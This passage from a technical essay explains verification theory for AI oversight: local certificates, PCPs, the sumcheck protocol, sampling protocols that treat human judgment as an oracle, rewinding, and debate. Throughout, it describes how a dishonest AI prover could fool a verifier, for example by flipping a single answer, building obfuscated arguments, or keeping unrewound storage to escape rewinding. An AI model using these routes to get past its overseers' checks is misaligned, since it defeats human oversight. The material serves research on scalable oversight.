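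In a network of a million computers, a name and a distance take about 20 bits each. The certificates can also count votes along the tree. Each certificate includes the number of "yes" votes in its branch, and each checker confirms that its number equals the sum of the numbers directly below it plus its own vote. If every check succeeds, the root has the correct total. A second count gives the number of voters, so certificates can turn a "most true" aggregator into a set of local checks that must all succeed.

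### How long certificates have to be

Certifying that a network is a path takes certificates whose length grows with the logarithm of the number of computers. Feuilloley gives a short argument for this. If each certificate has only five bits, there are 32 × 32 = 1,024 possible pairs of certificates at the ends of a link, so in a path of 4,000 computers two well-separated links must have the same pair in the same order. Cutting both links and joining the ends of the stretch between them makes a ring. Every checker in the ring sees the same certificates as before and accepts, although a ring is not a path. Göös and Suomela proved similar bounds for checkers that can see further and read their neighbours' names, by gluing short rings together into a longer one.

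They also sorted many properties by the length of certificate each one needs. The right-hand column below gives the order of magnitude for 1,000 computers, ignoring constant factors.

| Claim about a network of n computers | Bits per certificate | For n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| A given colouring has no clashes | none | 0 |
| Two colours are enough | constant | 1 |
| The marked links form a spanning tree | log n | 10 |
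| Two colours are not enough | log n | 10 |
| Three colours are not enough | between n²/log n and n² | 100,000 to 1,000,000 |
| The network is symmetric | n² | 1,000,000 |

Bousquet, Feuilloley and Zeitoun (2025), in *Complexity landscape for local certification*, point out that nobody has a solid explanation for why a few certificate sizes are so common. Other sizes do exist, because when the computers have names, for almost any length between log n and n², some property needs certificates of that length.

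The table shows that it can take much longer certificates to prove that three colours are not enough than to prove that they are. The prover can show that they are enough by handing out a colouring piece by piece, but to show that they are not, it has to rule out every colouring, and certificates for that can be almost as long as a description of the whole network. Some claims of absence have shorter certificates. A network fails to have a two-colouring only if it contains a ring of odd length, so the prover can point to one such ring and number its members. "The change opens no security hole" is also a claim of absence, and whether it has a short certificate depends on whether there is a compact reason why no hole exists.

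### When every checker needs the whole map

In a connected network of n computers, any property of the network's shape that an algorithm can decide can be verified with a proof of at most about n² bits per computer. The prover gives each computer a complete map of the network. Each computer checks that its neighbours have the same map and that the map matches its own surroundings. If every computer accepts, the map is correct, and each can work out the answer from it alone. The scheme is sound, but it doesn't divide the work, because every computer has to judge the whole network.

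Göös and Suomela proved that for some properties nothing much better is possible. For example, two networks of 100 computers each might be joined by a long chain of computers. Neither half has any symmetry of its own, so the whole network is symmetric only if the two halves are identical. Checkers in one half cannot see the other half, so the only information connecting them is in the certificates along the chain.

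There are about 2^4,400 different halves. If the certificates in a short stretch of the corridor hold fewer than about 4,400 bits together, there must be two different halves, G and H, for which the networks G–G and H–H have the same certificates in that stretch. Both networks are symmetric, so all their checkers accept. If G is then joined to H, with the old certificates kept on each side, every checker sees what it saw in one of the symmetric networks and accepts, even though G–H is not symmetric. To prevent this, the certificates in the stretch must hold nearly a full description of one half.

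A review can have the same structure. If the claim is that two long contracts impose the same obligations, a reviewer who reads one clause needs to know what the other contract contains. A short note is enough only if the contracts share some structure, such as matching clause numbers.

Certificates can be much shorter when less precision is required. The *diameter* of a network is the largest number of links between any two computers. Certifying that it is at most k takes at least about n/k bits per computer. Feuilloley reports, from work by Censor-Hillel, Paz and Perry, that about log n bits are enough if the checkers only have to accept diameters up to k and reject those above 2k. The certificates can give each computer's distance from a single root, because if every computer is within k links of the root, no two are more than 2k apart.

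### Isolated workers must answer from the same solution

Certificates help after a prover has produced a complete answer. In factored cognition, workers often have to produce the answer themselves, piece by piece, and two pieces may each be correct but belong to different answers.

Suppose four servers form a ring, and some of them must keep a copy of a database. No two neighbours should both keep a copy, and every server without one needs a neighbour that has one. Giving copies to servers 1 and 3 satisfies both rules, and so does giving them to 2 and 4. If one worker is asked whether server 1 should keep a copy and another is asked about server 2, both might say yes. Each answer is part of a valid solution, but they are incompatible because servers 1 and 2 are neighbours.

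*Fast Local Computation Algorithms* (Rubinfeld, Tamir and colleagues, 2011) defines a *local computation algorithm* as one that answers questions about small parts of a solution too large to write out, and requires all its answers, past and future, to fit a single correct solution. Deciding each server as the question comes up fails if the workers keep no shared record. *Space-efficient Local Computation Algorithms* (2011) notes that many such greedy methods arrive at very different solutions depending on the order of the questions.

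One remedy is to give all the workers the same list of random numbers, one for each server. A server keeps a copy unless a neighbour with a lower number keeps one. Suppose servers 1 to 4 have the numbers 70, 30, 90 and 50. A worker asked about server 3 looks at its neighbours, 2 and 4, which both have lower numbers. Server 2 has the lowest number in its neighbourhood, so it keeps a copy and server 3 doesn't. A second worker asked about server 2 reaches the same conclusion without speaking to the first. In a larger network the worker may have to follow a chain of falling numbers, but long chains are rare. The chance that ten given servers in a row have steadily falling numbers is one in 3.6 million.

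*New Complexity Classes in Locally Checkable Labeling for Local Computation Algorithms* (2026) still calls consistency the main challenge in designing these algorithms, and notes that any randomness must be the same for every question. The rule that all times are in seconds serves the same purpose for the shop's programmers as the shared list.

Some questions have no local method. Rubinfeld and colleagues give the example of whether a long list has an odd number of "yes" entries. A single unread entry could change the answer, so a worker has to read them all. This question has a short certificate, a running count along a spanning tree, but a checker at every node has to confirm its own part of the count.

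### What the theorems take for granted

These schemes allow the prover to lie but assume that the checkers never make mistakes, which real checkers do. *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025) placed language models at the nodes of small networks, let them exchange messages only with their neighbours, and asked them to solve problems such as agreeing on a colouring or choosing a leader. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, solved 80% of the tasks on networks of up to 16 agents. In a separate test of the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash, success fell to nearly zero at 100 agents. These models are far behind current ones, so the percentages are out of date, and the agents were finding solutions rather than checking certificates. One of the failures is still relevant. The agents generally believed what their neighbours told them, even when it was wrong, and a scheme is sound only if its checkers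 don't do this.

Honest mistakes in the certificates cause a different problem, because in an ordinary scheme one wrong digit can make a checker reject a true claim. *Distributed Local Verification using Proofs with(out) Errors* (Garncarek, Jurdziński and colleagues, 2026) describes checkers that accept if they can make the certificates around them consistent by correcting a few. To tolerate e errors near each node, these checkers look 2e + 1 links away instead of one. If every computer has ten neighbours, tolerating a single error means looking three links away, which can increase the view from 11 computers to 911.

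*Short Graph Sketches Suffice for Error-resilient Leader Verification in CONGEST* (2026), a later paper by the same group, proves that checkers need a wider view to tolerate errors. Suppose the claim is that a network has exactly one leader, and each certificate gives the distance to that leader. A path of seven computers with a leader at one end has the certificates 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. If an error changes the 4 to a 2, the middle checker sees 2, 3, 2 and must still accept, because the claim is true. If there is instead a leader at each end, with certificates 0, 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0, the middle checker sees the same 2, 3, 2 and must accept. The other checkers see nothing unusual, so no checker detects the second leader. In general, no scheme for this claim can tolerate e errors if checkers see only e links away, however long the certificates are. For networks without loops, the paper also shows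 how to compress the wider view into a short summary, so checkers need more information but not a full map of their surroundings.

The theorems also assume that someone has defined the claim exactly and that the checkers know who their neighbours are. If each function's certificate recorded the time limit's unit, reviewers comparing certificates would find the shop's bug, but only if someone had listed the login and checkout functions as neighbours.

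Finally, soundness guarantees only that at least one checker will reject a false claim. In a ring of 1,001 computers, a dishonest prover who claims that two colours are enough can alternate 0 and 1 all the way round, so that the only clash is where the ends meet. The two computers there reject and the other 999 accept, so a reviewer who skips those two will find nothing wrong. Feuilloley describes stricter schemes in which many checkers must reject if the network is far from correct, but this ring is very close to correct, because removing one link would make the claim true.

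## Theorems on checking a random sample of parts

In the ring of 1,001 computers, the false certificates clash on a single link, so a reviewer who checks one link at random has a one in 1,001 chance of finding the clash. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give similar odds for a conference schedule. An organizer who checks one of its J requirements at random, such as whether a speaker has two talks at once, has at least a 1/J chance of catching a faulty schedule. This guarantee is weak when J is large. Around 1990, complexity theorists found that a prover can rewrite a proof so that a false claim causes errors in a large share of the text. A verifier can then check the proof by reading a few random places.

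### The PCP theorem

A *probabilistically checkable proof*, or PCP, is a long text of which the verifier reads only a few randomly chosen symbols. The PCP theorem, which Arora, Lund, Motwani, Sudan and Szegedy completed in 1992, applies to every claim in NP. These are the claims for which an ordinary proof exists that a computer can check in reasonable time, such as "this network has a three-colouring". For each of them there is a PCP format, at most polynomially longer than the ordinary proof, with three properties:

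- If the claim is true, some text in this format makes the verifier accept every time.
- If the claim is false, the verifier rejects at least half the time, whatever the prover has written.
- The verifier reads a fixed number of bits, which is the same for a claim of one page and a claim of a million pages.

Twenty independent repetitions reduce the chance of accepting a false claim from one half to less than one in a million. *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds* (Chiesa and Liu, 2020) also describes very fast verifiers, whose running time depends on the input's length and the logarithm of the number of steps in the computation. When a computation grows from a million steps to a quintillion, that logarithm only triples, from about 20 to about 60.

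### How encoding spreads a single error

Suppose a proof contains a list of ten numbers between 0 and 1,008, and all arithmetic wraps around at 1,009, so that 1,009 counts as 0. Instead of the list, the prover takes the polynomial of degree at most 9 that passes through the ten numbers and writes down its values at all 1,009 points. Two different such polynomials agree at no more than nine points, so changing one number in the list changes at least 1,000 of the 1,009 values. Comparing the old and new values at one random point reveals the difference at least 99% of the time.

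A dishonest prover could also write 1,009 values that lie on no such polynomial. To guard against this, the verifier can read ten values, which determine a polynomial, and check whether a random eleventh value lies on it. Practical schemes use more efficient tests of the same kind.

The rules that the proof must satisfy need similar treatment. Each rule becomes an equation whose error is 0 if the proof obeys it. If only one of 1,000 equations fails, a reviewer who samples equations will probably miss it. But suppose the verifier multiplies each error by a separate random number and adds up the results. If one error is nonzero, the total is nonzero for all but one in 1,009 choices of that error's multiplier. The total depends on all 1,000 equations, so the verifier needs a way to check a long sum without adding it up.

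### The sumcheck protocol on three servers

The *sumcheck protocol*, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan introduced in 1990, does this through an exchange of messages with the prover. Suppose three servers are in a row and no two neighbours may restart together, so five schedules are permitted. Let x, y and z be 1 for a server that restarts and 0 for one that stays up. The formula g(x, y, z) = (1 − xy)(1 − yz) equals 1 for a permitted schedule and 0 for any other, so the claim is that g adds up to 5 over all eight schedules. The arithmetic is done modulo 101.

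1. The prover adds up g over both values of y and z, leaves x open, and sends the result, 3 − x. The verifier inserts x = 0 and x = 1 and gets 3 + 2 = 5, as claimed. It then picks a random number for x, say 5, which gives −2.
2. The prover now has to show that g(5, y, z) adds up to −2. It sends (1 − 5y)(2 − y). The values at 0 and 1 are 2 and −4, which add up to −2. The verifier picks y = 3 and gets 14.
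3. The prover sends −14 + 42z. The values are −14 and 28, which add up to 14. The verifier picks z = 2 and gets 70.
4. The verifier calculates g(5, 3, 2) = (1 − 15)(1 − 6) = 70 itself. The numbers match, so it accepts.

Suppose the prover claims that there are six schedules. Sending the true polynomial, 3 − x, would expose the false claim at once, so the prover might send 4 − 2x, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 6. This false polynomial agrees with the true one only at x = 1. At x = 5 it gives −6 instead of −2, so the prover has to defend another false total in the next round. The prover escapes only if one of the verifier's random numbers is a point where the false and true polynomials agree. There is at most one such point in the first round, two in the second and one in the third, so the chance of escape is at most 4 in 101. Otherwise the verifier detects the false claim through its own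 calculation in the last step.

With 100 servers, the sum has 2^100 terms. The verifier checks 100 short polynomials and calculates the formula once. If the arithmetic wraps around at a prime above 2^100, a cheating prover's chance of success is below one in 10^27.

An *interactive proof* is any such exchange in which a true claim can pass and a false one almost always fails. Shamir used sumcheck to prove that interactive proofs with a single prover can solve every problem in PSPACE, the same class that Irving and colleagues showed debate can solve.

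### Human judgment has no formula

In the last step of the example, the verifier calculated g(5, 3, 2). No schedule restarts the first server five times, but the formula still has a value at that point. Suppose instead that an experienced engineer decides which schedules are acceptable, by a rule that nobody can write down. The engineer can judge the eight real schedules but can't say anything about (5, 3, 2). A polynomial can match the eight answers, but its value at (5, 3, 2) depends on all of them, so the verifier would have to ask about every schedule to calculate it.

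Complexity theorists represent such a judge as an *oracle*, a black box that answers single questions and that neither party can inspect. A proof system *relativizes* if it still works when the computation consults an arbitrary oracle. The classical results don't relativize. Chiesa and Liu recall an earlier proof that when computations can consult a random oracle, interactive proofs almost surely fail to cover PSPACE.

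According to *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026), the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute considers relativization a requirement for any interactive proof meant for AI safety. Protocols with two competing AIs can meet this requirement, but they assume that one of the AIs argues for the truth.

### When the output depends on every answer

Chiesa and Liu proved that for any time limit t, some t-step computation that consults a random oracle has no PCP whose verifier needs substantially less time than t. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) shows that the number of queries the verifier makes to the oracle still has to grow in proportion to t even if the verifier and prover exchange messages over many rounds and security is required only against provers with limited computing power.

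A small example shows why. Suppose a computation collects 1,000 yes/no judgments and reports whether the number of yeses is even. If there are 500 yeses, an honest prover can convince the verifier that the number is even. If one judgment then changes from no to yes, the claim is false, but a dishonest prover can behave exactly as the honest one did before the change. A verifier who asks only 50 of the 1,000 questions will probably miss the changed judgment, see the same evidence as when the claim was true, and accept. Barbara and colleagues construct their cheating prover in essentially this way, by running the honest one with a single answer reversed.

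The "all true" rule for the shop's software has the same weakness, because a verifier who never asks about the one false leaf can't know the change is unsafe. Proving that the change is *unsafe* is much easier, since the prover can name the false leaf and the verifier needs to ask only one question.

In a random oracle, one answer reveals nothing about the next. Human judgments are more regular. Chiesa and Liu suggest that the known techniques might work for an oracle that the verifier can learn from a few questions, because a simulation could then replace the oracle. But to use this in a review, somebody would first have to show that the simulation agrees with the person it replaces, including on the unusual cases where a mistake is most likely.

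### Robust computations need few checks

Chen, Kalai and Xi avoid the impossibility results by restricting the computation. They call a computation *ε-robust* if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. The output can be false only if more than a fraction ε of the answers are wrong, so random sampling is likely to find a wrong answer.

Their simplest protocol has four steps:

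1. The prover runs the whole computation and records every question to the oracle with its answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short digital fingerprint of this list. The fingerprint commits the prover to the list, so it can later reveal any entry but can't change one.
3. It gives a short cryptographic proof that the committed list leads to the claimed output under the computation's rules.
4. The verifier picks random entries, has the prover reveal them, and puts the same questions to the oracle. It rejects if any answer differs.

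The prover must commit to the list before it sees the sample. Otherwise, it could answer the sampled questions correctly and give false answers to the rest.

If more than a share ε of the answers are wrong, k random checks miss all of them with probability below (1 − ε)^k. For ε = 0.05 and k = 59, this bound is 0.95^59, or just under 5%. The number of checks needed depends on ε and the acceptable risk, but not on the size of the computation.

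| Robustness ε | Checks for a 5% risk of missing a false claim | Checks for a 1% risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 9 | 13 |
| 0.05 | 59 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 4,603 |

If a review has a robustness of 0.05, 59 checks are enough whether it has 1,000 leaves or a million. With a robustness of 0.001, sampling still helps for a million leaves, but for 1,000 it would be less work to read them all.

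The fingerprint and the short proof are secure only against provers with limited computing power, and only if certain cryptographic functions are hard to break. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that are secure against provers with unlimited power, but the verifier has to do more. The number of messages grows with the depth of the computation, and part of the verifier's work still grows with the number of oracle questions.

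These protocols also had difficulty with questions that depend on earlier answers. One wrong early answer can change the later questions, and a prover might switch between several slightly different versions of the early answers. Chen and colleagues prevent this by making the prover send a checksum of each level's questions and answers at the start. The number of oracle questions then grows roughly in proportion to the number of levels.

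Every version requires an explicit description of how the questions arise and how the answers combine. For a decomposition tree, somebody must already have written down the splits and the aggregator. Chen and colleagues leave open what to do when the verifier has no such description, for instance because nobody knows how to perform the task.

### Oracles with low-degree structure

Another way around the impossibility results is to restrict the oracle, with no limit on how fragile the computation can be. The oracle's answers must be the values of a polynomial of fairly low degree, and the verifier must be able to evaluate that polynomial at any point, including points that don't correspond to an ordinary question.

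The prover constructs a polynomial G for the questions, so that G(1) is the first question, G(2) the second, and so on, and a polynomial F for the answers. If every answer is correct, F(u) equals the oracle's answer to G(u) at every point u. The prover commits to both polynomials and proves that the computation reaches the claimed output with these questions and answers. The verifier then picks one random u, has the prover reveal G(u) and F(u), and asks the oracle the single question G(u).

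One question is enough because a single wrong answer makes F differ from the correct polynomial almost everywhere. For a million questions and an oracle of degree 100, the two can agree at no more than 100 million points, out of 2^128 or more. Barbara and colleagues observe that the argument in which the verifier overlooks one changed answer doesn't work here, because two different low-degree oracles differ at almost every point. The guarantee again holds only against provers with limited computing power. Chiesa and Liu had shown that PCPs, which must withstand provers with unlimited computing power, remain impossible for some computations with random low-degree oracles.

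Chen and colleagues suggest using a database, such as a copy of the web, as an oracle of this kind, since any table of data can be extended to a low-degree polynomial. But evaluating the extension at a random point generally requires the whole table, so the verifier would need a trusted party to do it. The obstacle is more basic for human judgment, because G(u) is an algebraic mixture of all the questions in the computation, and nobody could read it as a question about a login function.

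### Rewinding a model to a saved state

A person who checks an AI model often controls the computer it runs on, so they can save the model's state, ask a question, restore the state and ask another. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) uses this ability to replace the cryptography in the protocol for robust computations.

The prover computes a long encoded proof, as in a PCP, but doesn't send it. To read each symbol, the verifier restores the prover to its state just after finishing the proof and asks for that symbol. Since the prover has no memory of earlier requests, it can't adapt its answers to them, so it answers as if it had written down the whole proof in advance. The verifier recovers some of the recorded questions and answers from this proof and compares them with the oracle, as before.

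For an ε-robust computation, Guan and colleagues prove the following:

- An honest prover always convinces the verifier of a correct output.
- A dishonest prover, even with unlimited computing power, succeeds with a probability of at most 1/3 per run. Since the runs are independent, 26 of them reduce this to less than one in a trillion.
- The number of questions to the oracle is proportional to 1/ε.
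- After reading the description of the computation once, the verifier needs time roughly proportional to the length of the input and output plus 1/ε.
- The honest prover's work is roughly proportional to the size of the original computation.

Another reason to avoid cryptography, according to Guan and colleagues, is that it rests on unproven assumptions that AI is putting under growing scrutiny. They mention a faster algorithm for the elliptic-curve problem behind much of today's encryption. The algorithm depends on the recent AI results about 3-SAT, which they describe as still under review.

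The guarantee fails if the prover has any storage that the verifier does not rewind. A language model that only produces text on the verifier's machine is easy to rewind. An AI agent that can write to a file, send a message or change a website could leave information that it could read after being rewound, so the verifier would also have to rewind or block all of these channels.

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on images of handwritten digits, following an experiment by Irving and colleagues. The oracle was a small classifier that takes only six of an image's bright pixels as input and predicts the digit with 59.4% accuracy. Each computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from the same image and determined whether a majority of its predictions matched a given digit. The smallest computations used 256 sets and the largest used 2^26, or about 67 million.

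The verifier needed a median of about 76 oracle queries at every size, with a chance of accepting a false output below one in a trillion. At the largest size, it made 840,000 times fewer queries than the full computation. It was slower than the full computation up to about seven million sets, but took only an eighth as long for 67 million. The prover took about 60 times as long as the full computation. These tests replaced each classifier query with a table lookup, so the verifier would save more time with a slower oracle.

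The number of queries stayed constant because the robustness did, with a median between 0.30 and 0.32. Guan and colleagues had selected 50 images with a robustness of at least 1/8 in the smallest computation. A robustness of 0.31 means that about 81% of the guesses were for the correct digit, far above the classifier's average of 59.4%. Guan and colleagues also point out that this task didn't need a prover, because the verifier could have estimated the majority itself from about as many random sets of pixels. A prover becomes useful when the computation processes the answers further or chooses later questions based on earlier ones, which these computations did not do.

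The protocol also verifies only what the classifier's majority guess is. If most guesses for an image of a 5 were "6", then "6" would count as the correct output and an honest prover could prove it. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about the proofs of Chen and colleagues, in which human judgments define what is correct.

### Whether redundancy makes a judgment robust

Chen and colleagues think robustness is a natural assumption when the oracle is a person. People make mistakes, so an output that changes with a few of their answers would not mean much. They add that many tasks could be made robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer.

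Asking more people about each leaf doesn't make the "all true" rule more robust, because robustness counts wrong answers as a share of *all* answers, and asking more people increases the total. In the code review, one of the 1,000 leaves is false. If one person judges each leaf, a dishonest prover has to misreport one answer out of 1,000. If three people judge each leaf, it has to misreport two out of 3,000, which is a smaller share. With 101 people per leaf, it has to misreport 51 out of 101,000. As the number of people grows, the share approaches one in 2,000, and it never exceeds the original one in 1,000.

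| People per leaf | Total answers | Lies needed to hide one false leaf | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1 | 950 |
| 3 | 3,000 | 2 | about 2,330 |
| 101 | 101,000 | 51 | about 5,760 |

Redundancy thus makes sampling take more work here, but it does protect against honest slips. If three people each misjudge a leaf 1% of the time, independently, their majority is wrong 0.03% of the time. The improvement is much smaller if they share a misconception. A dishonest prover, however, can concentrate its lies on the one leaf that matters, whereas honest slips are scattered over the tree.

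Chen and colleagues introduce the problem with a legal contract in which every passage must be correct. That is also an "all true" rule, so their sampling protocol would miss a single bad passage. A verdict that depends on one answer can still be meaningful, since a single security hole can make a whole system insecure.

A "most true" rule is robust when the margin is large. If 81% of 1,000 answers are yes, reversing the majority requires changing about 31% of all the answers. If 51% are yes, changing about 1% is enough. When majorities are nested over several levels, a smaller share of changes can reverse the result. Suppose every claim in a tree of depth d has three subclaims and follows their majority. Reversing a claim can require reversing only two of its subclaims, so changing 2^d of the 3^d leaves can be enough to reverse the verdict at the top. At a depth of 7, that is 128 of 2,187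 leaves, or 5.9%. At a depth of 12, it is less than 0.8%.

The surest way to gain robustness is to change the claim to one about the defect rate, such as "At most 1% of these functions have a defect." A random sample can test this claim, even with a few wrong answers, if the true rate is far from 1%. Such a claim may be enough for spelling mistakes in a manual, but for security holes it is much weaker than the one the shop's owner cares about.

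Repeated questions cause another difficulty when the oracle is a person. The protocols assume that the oracle always answers the same question the same way, so they reject after a single mismatch. If a reviewer errs on 1% of the checks, an honest prover passes 59 checks in a row only 55% of the time. Zhang and colleagues analyse this trade-off in their own model, where every additional check guards against false claims but gives a true one another chance to fail. Allowing up to five mismatches in 200 checks reduces the risks of rejecting a true claim and accepting a false one to about 2% each, given a robustness of 0.05 and independent errors.

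### Who has to show that a judgment is robust

None of these protocols tests for robustness. If a computation is fragile, a dishonest prover can pass every check. Someone therefore has to establish robustness beforehand, and Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic oversight tasks are robust.

Sometimes the aggregator alone is enough to tell whether a computation is robust. An "all true" rule over 1,000 leaves, for example, isn't. For other rules, such as a majority, robustness depends on the case. Guan and colleagues could calculate the exact robustness of their digit computations by counting votes, because they had all the classifier's answers. The protocol is meant to save the work of getting all those answers. In a more complicated computation, finding the smallest set of answers that would change the output can be NP-hard, even for someone who has all the answers.

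A developer could fully evaluate a sample of past cases and measure how many answers would have to change in each to flip the verdict. The results would be good evidence about similar cases, but weaker evidence about work from an untrusted model, which might produce cases where very few answers decide the verdict. The developer can't rely on the prover's assurance either, because the protocol is meant to avoid trusting the prover.

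The burden therefore falls on whoever proposes to rely on the check. Zhang and colleagues require bounds, specific to each application, on how often a check passes a false claim and how often a person carries it out wrongly. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) likewise lists claims that an AI developer must defend before deployment, and its argument depends on a comparable assumption that small changes in the inputs do not affect the result. For a robust review, the developer would have to publish the splits and the aggregator, state a value of ε, and let outsiders search for a small set of answers that reverses the verdict.

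## Theorems on debates in which an opponent picks the part to check

A random sample of the 1,000 leaves in the shop's review will probably miss the one false leaf, but an opponent who knows where it is can point it out. Debate protocols are meant to get this help from a second AI system. They also don't need a formula for human judgment, because the judge only answers ordinary questions. The theorems about these protocols differ mainly in what they assume the opponent can find out.

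### Debaters with unlimited computing power

Irving and colleagues proved in 2018 that debate between debaters with unlimited computing power can settle every problem in PSPACE. A long computation with a small memory shows why the debaters need that power. Suppose a prover claims that a computation of 2^40 steps, about a trillion, ends in "yes". The prover states what the memory contains halfway through. If the true answer is "no", at least one half of the computation can't run as the prover says. The opponent picks that half, the prover states the memory contents at its midpoint, and so on. After 40 rounds a single step remains, and the judge checks it, answering one question if the step consults human judgment.

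The judge has little to do, but the debaters have to know the memory contents at every midpoint. A computation with 1,000 bits of memory can run for 2^1000 steps, which no computer could carry out, yet a debate about it would take only about 1,000 rounds. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2024) object that assuming debaters have this knowledge permits protocols in which the honest side can win only by a brute-force search through all possible solutions.

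### An argument with a flaw that nobody can find

When computing power is limited, a dishonest prover can use an *obfuscated argument*, which both sides know contains a flaw that neither can feasibly locate. Researchers discovered the problem in debates between people, and its standard mathematical example is factoring.

A computer can quickly determine that a number is composite without finding any of its factors. If N is prime and does not divide a, then a^(N−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N. For N = 91 and a = 2, the remainder is 64, so 91 is not prime, and the calculation doesn't use its factors, 7 and 13. The Miller–Rabin test refines this idea, and one round takes about 2,000 multiplications on a 617-digit number, a common size in RSA encryption. RSA relies on nobody being able to find the two prime factors of such a number.

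Suppose a dishonest prover claims that N, a 617-digit product of two primes, is prime. A composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root, so the prover splits the candidates up to the square root into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Exactly one of these ten subclaims is false. The opponent knows this from the quick test, but doesn't know which one. It picks a range, the prover splits that range into ten, and they continue for about 309 levels until they reach a leaf such as "this number does not divide N", which the judge checks with one division. An opponent that guesses has about a 1 in 10^308 chance of reaching the false leaf.

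This tree is an exact decomposition, its leaves are easy to check, and both sides can easily produce it. Someone can therefore find a good split even when no one can find the error in it.

The example requires factoring to be hard, and AI has recently produced new results on factoring. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor a 270-digit number in September, but that 617-digit numbers still could not be factored. In October, *Deterministic Factoring in Time N^o(1)* (Rousseau, 2026) gave a machine-checked proof that a method without random choices can factor any N in N^o(1) steps. The best earlier bound was about N^(1/5). The method builds on the technique used to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and its bound still allows the time to grow faster than any polynomial in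 the number of digits. *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that papers from Google removed the unproven assumptions from the analysis of the number field sieve, an existing factoring method, but did not make it faster.

In late November there were rumours of a breakthrough in factoring. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson rejected the rumour of a practical polynomial-time method, according to EconoTimes' *Aaronson Rejects Rumors of Practical RSA-Breaking Factoring Method* (2026). On 30 November, Germany's cybersecurity agency was examining claims that someone had broken 617-digit RSA, according to Tangermann's *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* (2026). As of that date, nobody had published a feasible way to factor such numbers.

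If somebody does, other examples will remain. A hash function that turns every 300-digit number into a 77-digit one must give the same result for some pair of numbers, because there are fewer possible results than inputs. A prover who claims that no such pair exists is wrong, but its opponent may be unable to find one.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a companion post to the 2024 paper, explores a possible defence. The opponent multiplies two primes of its own and asks a fresh copy of the prover which range contains a factor. If the copy can't tell, the prover's confident answers about N are probably a bluff. The opponent must therefore be able to make up problems that look just like the real one but whose answers it knows. That is easy for products of two primes, but not for some puzzles about hash functions, where making up a puzzle with a known solution is as hard as solving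 one. The post leaves open which problems the defence would work for.

### Writing the whole argument out

*Doubly-efficient debate*, the subject of the 2024 paper, prevents obfuscation by requiring the prover to write out its full argument. Its simplest version has three steps:

1. The prover writes down every step of its reasoning, including its predictions of what a person would say wherever the reasoning calls for human judgment.
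2. The opponent names one step that it considers wrong, together with the earlier entries on which that step depends.
3. The judge reads only these entries and decides whether the step is correct.

For an argument of T steps, the honest side needs time roughly proportional to T log T, and the number of human judgments does not depend on T. Even a dishonest side with unlimited computing power can't overturn the result. The argument about ranges fails here because the prover would have to write out about 10^308 divisions.

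People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat human judgment as random. In their example, an AI system reviews the literature on whether caffeine helps students learn, and excludes a study because of a methodological flaw. It predicts that 75% of people would call the flaw clear. If the opponent disputes this, the judge asks people whether the flaw is clear and compares the share who say yes with 75%.

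Small errors in such percentages can add up over many steps. The theorem therefore assumes that if no percentage is off by more than δ, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kδ. K is small when the final answer is an average over many answers, and large when it depends on whether the number of yes answers is odd, since a single answer can then reverse the result. Under this assumption, the number of human judgments grows with K² instead of T. Even when K is 1, however, the constants in the proof require about 20 million answers to settle one dispute. Theorists rarely try to make such constants small, so a practical version might need far fewer answers.

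The requirement to write everything out is more restrictive. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers an AI system that has absorbed shortcuts from a huge amount of training data, so it solves a problem in a few steps that people can't judge. A version that people could check might be far too long to write. If the system takes 1,000 steps and each expands into 1,000 steps that a person can judge, the full argument has a million steps. A recursive debate would expand only the disputed step, for a total of 2,000. With one more level of expansion, the debate would have 3,000 steps and the full argument a billion. But this saving depends on the opponent knowing which step to dispute, which an obfuscated argument prevents.

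### Estimating probabilities instead of finding the error

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) keeps the recursion but gives the opponent an easier task. The opponent, now called an *estimator*, only has to assign each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then has to find an error in these probabilities. If neither side can locate the flaw in an argument, the prover can't benefit from it.

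In the corrected version of July 2026, a debate goes as follows:

1. The prover answers the main question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is "yes". A random draw with this probability produces "yes" or "no", and the prover gets a small reward if its own answer matches.
2. The prover says whether the estimate is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
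3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw selects one of these combinations, and the aggregator turns it into an answer, which counts as 1 for true and 0 for false. The prover gains the difference between this number and the earlier estimate if it named the right direction, and loses it if it named the wrong one.
5. The prover picks a subclaim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that subclaim and its estimated probability.
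6. At a leaf, a person's judgment takes the place of the random draw.

The prover and the estimator play a zero-sum game. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ with each level, so the comparison with human judgment counts most.

For example, the claim might be that most of nine papers support a drug, when in fact six do. With one level of splitting and ρ = 3, the first reward is 1/9, differences in the next round have weight 1/3, and differences at the leaf have weight 1. An honest estimator gives 100%, so the prover receives 1/9 and can gain nothing more.

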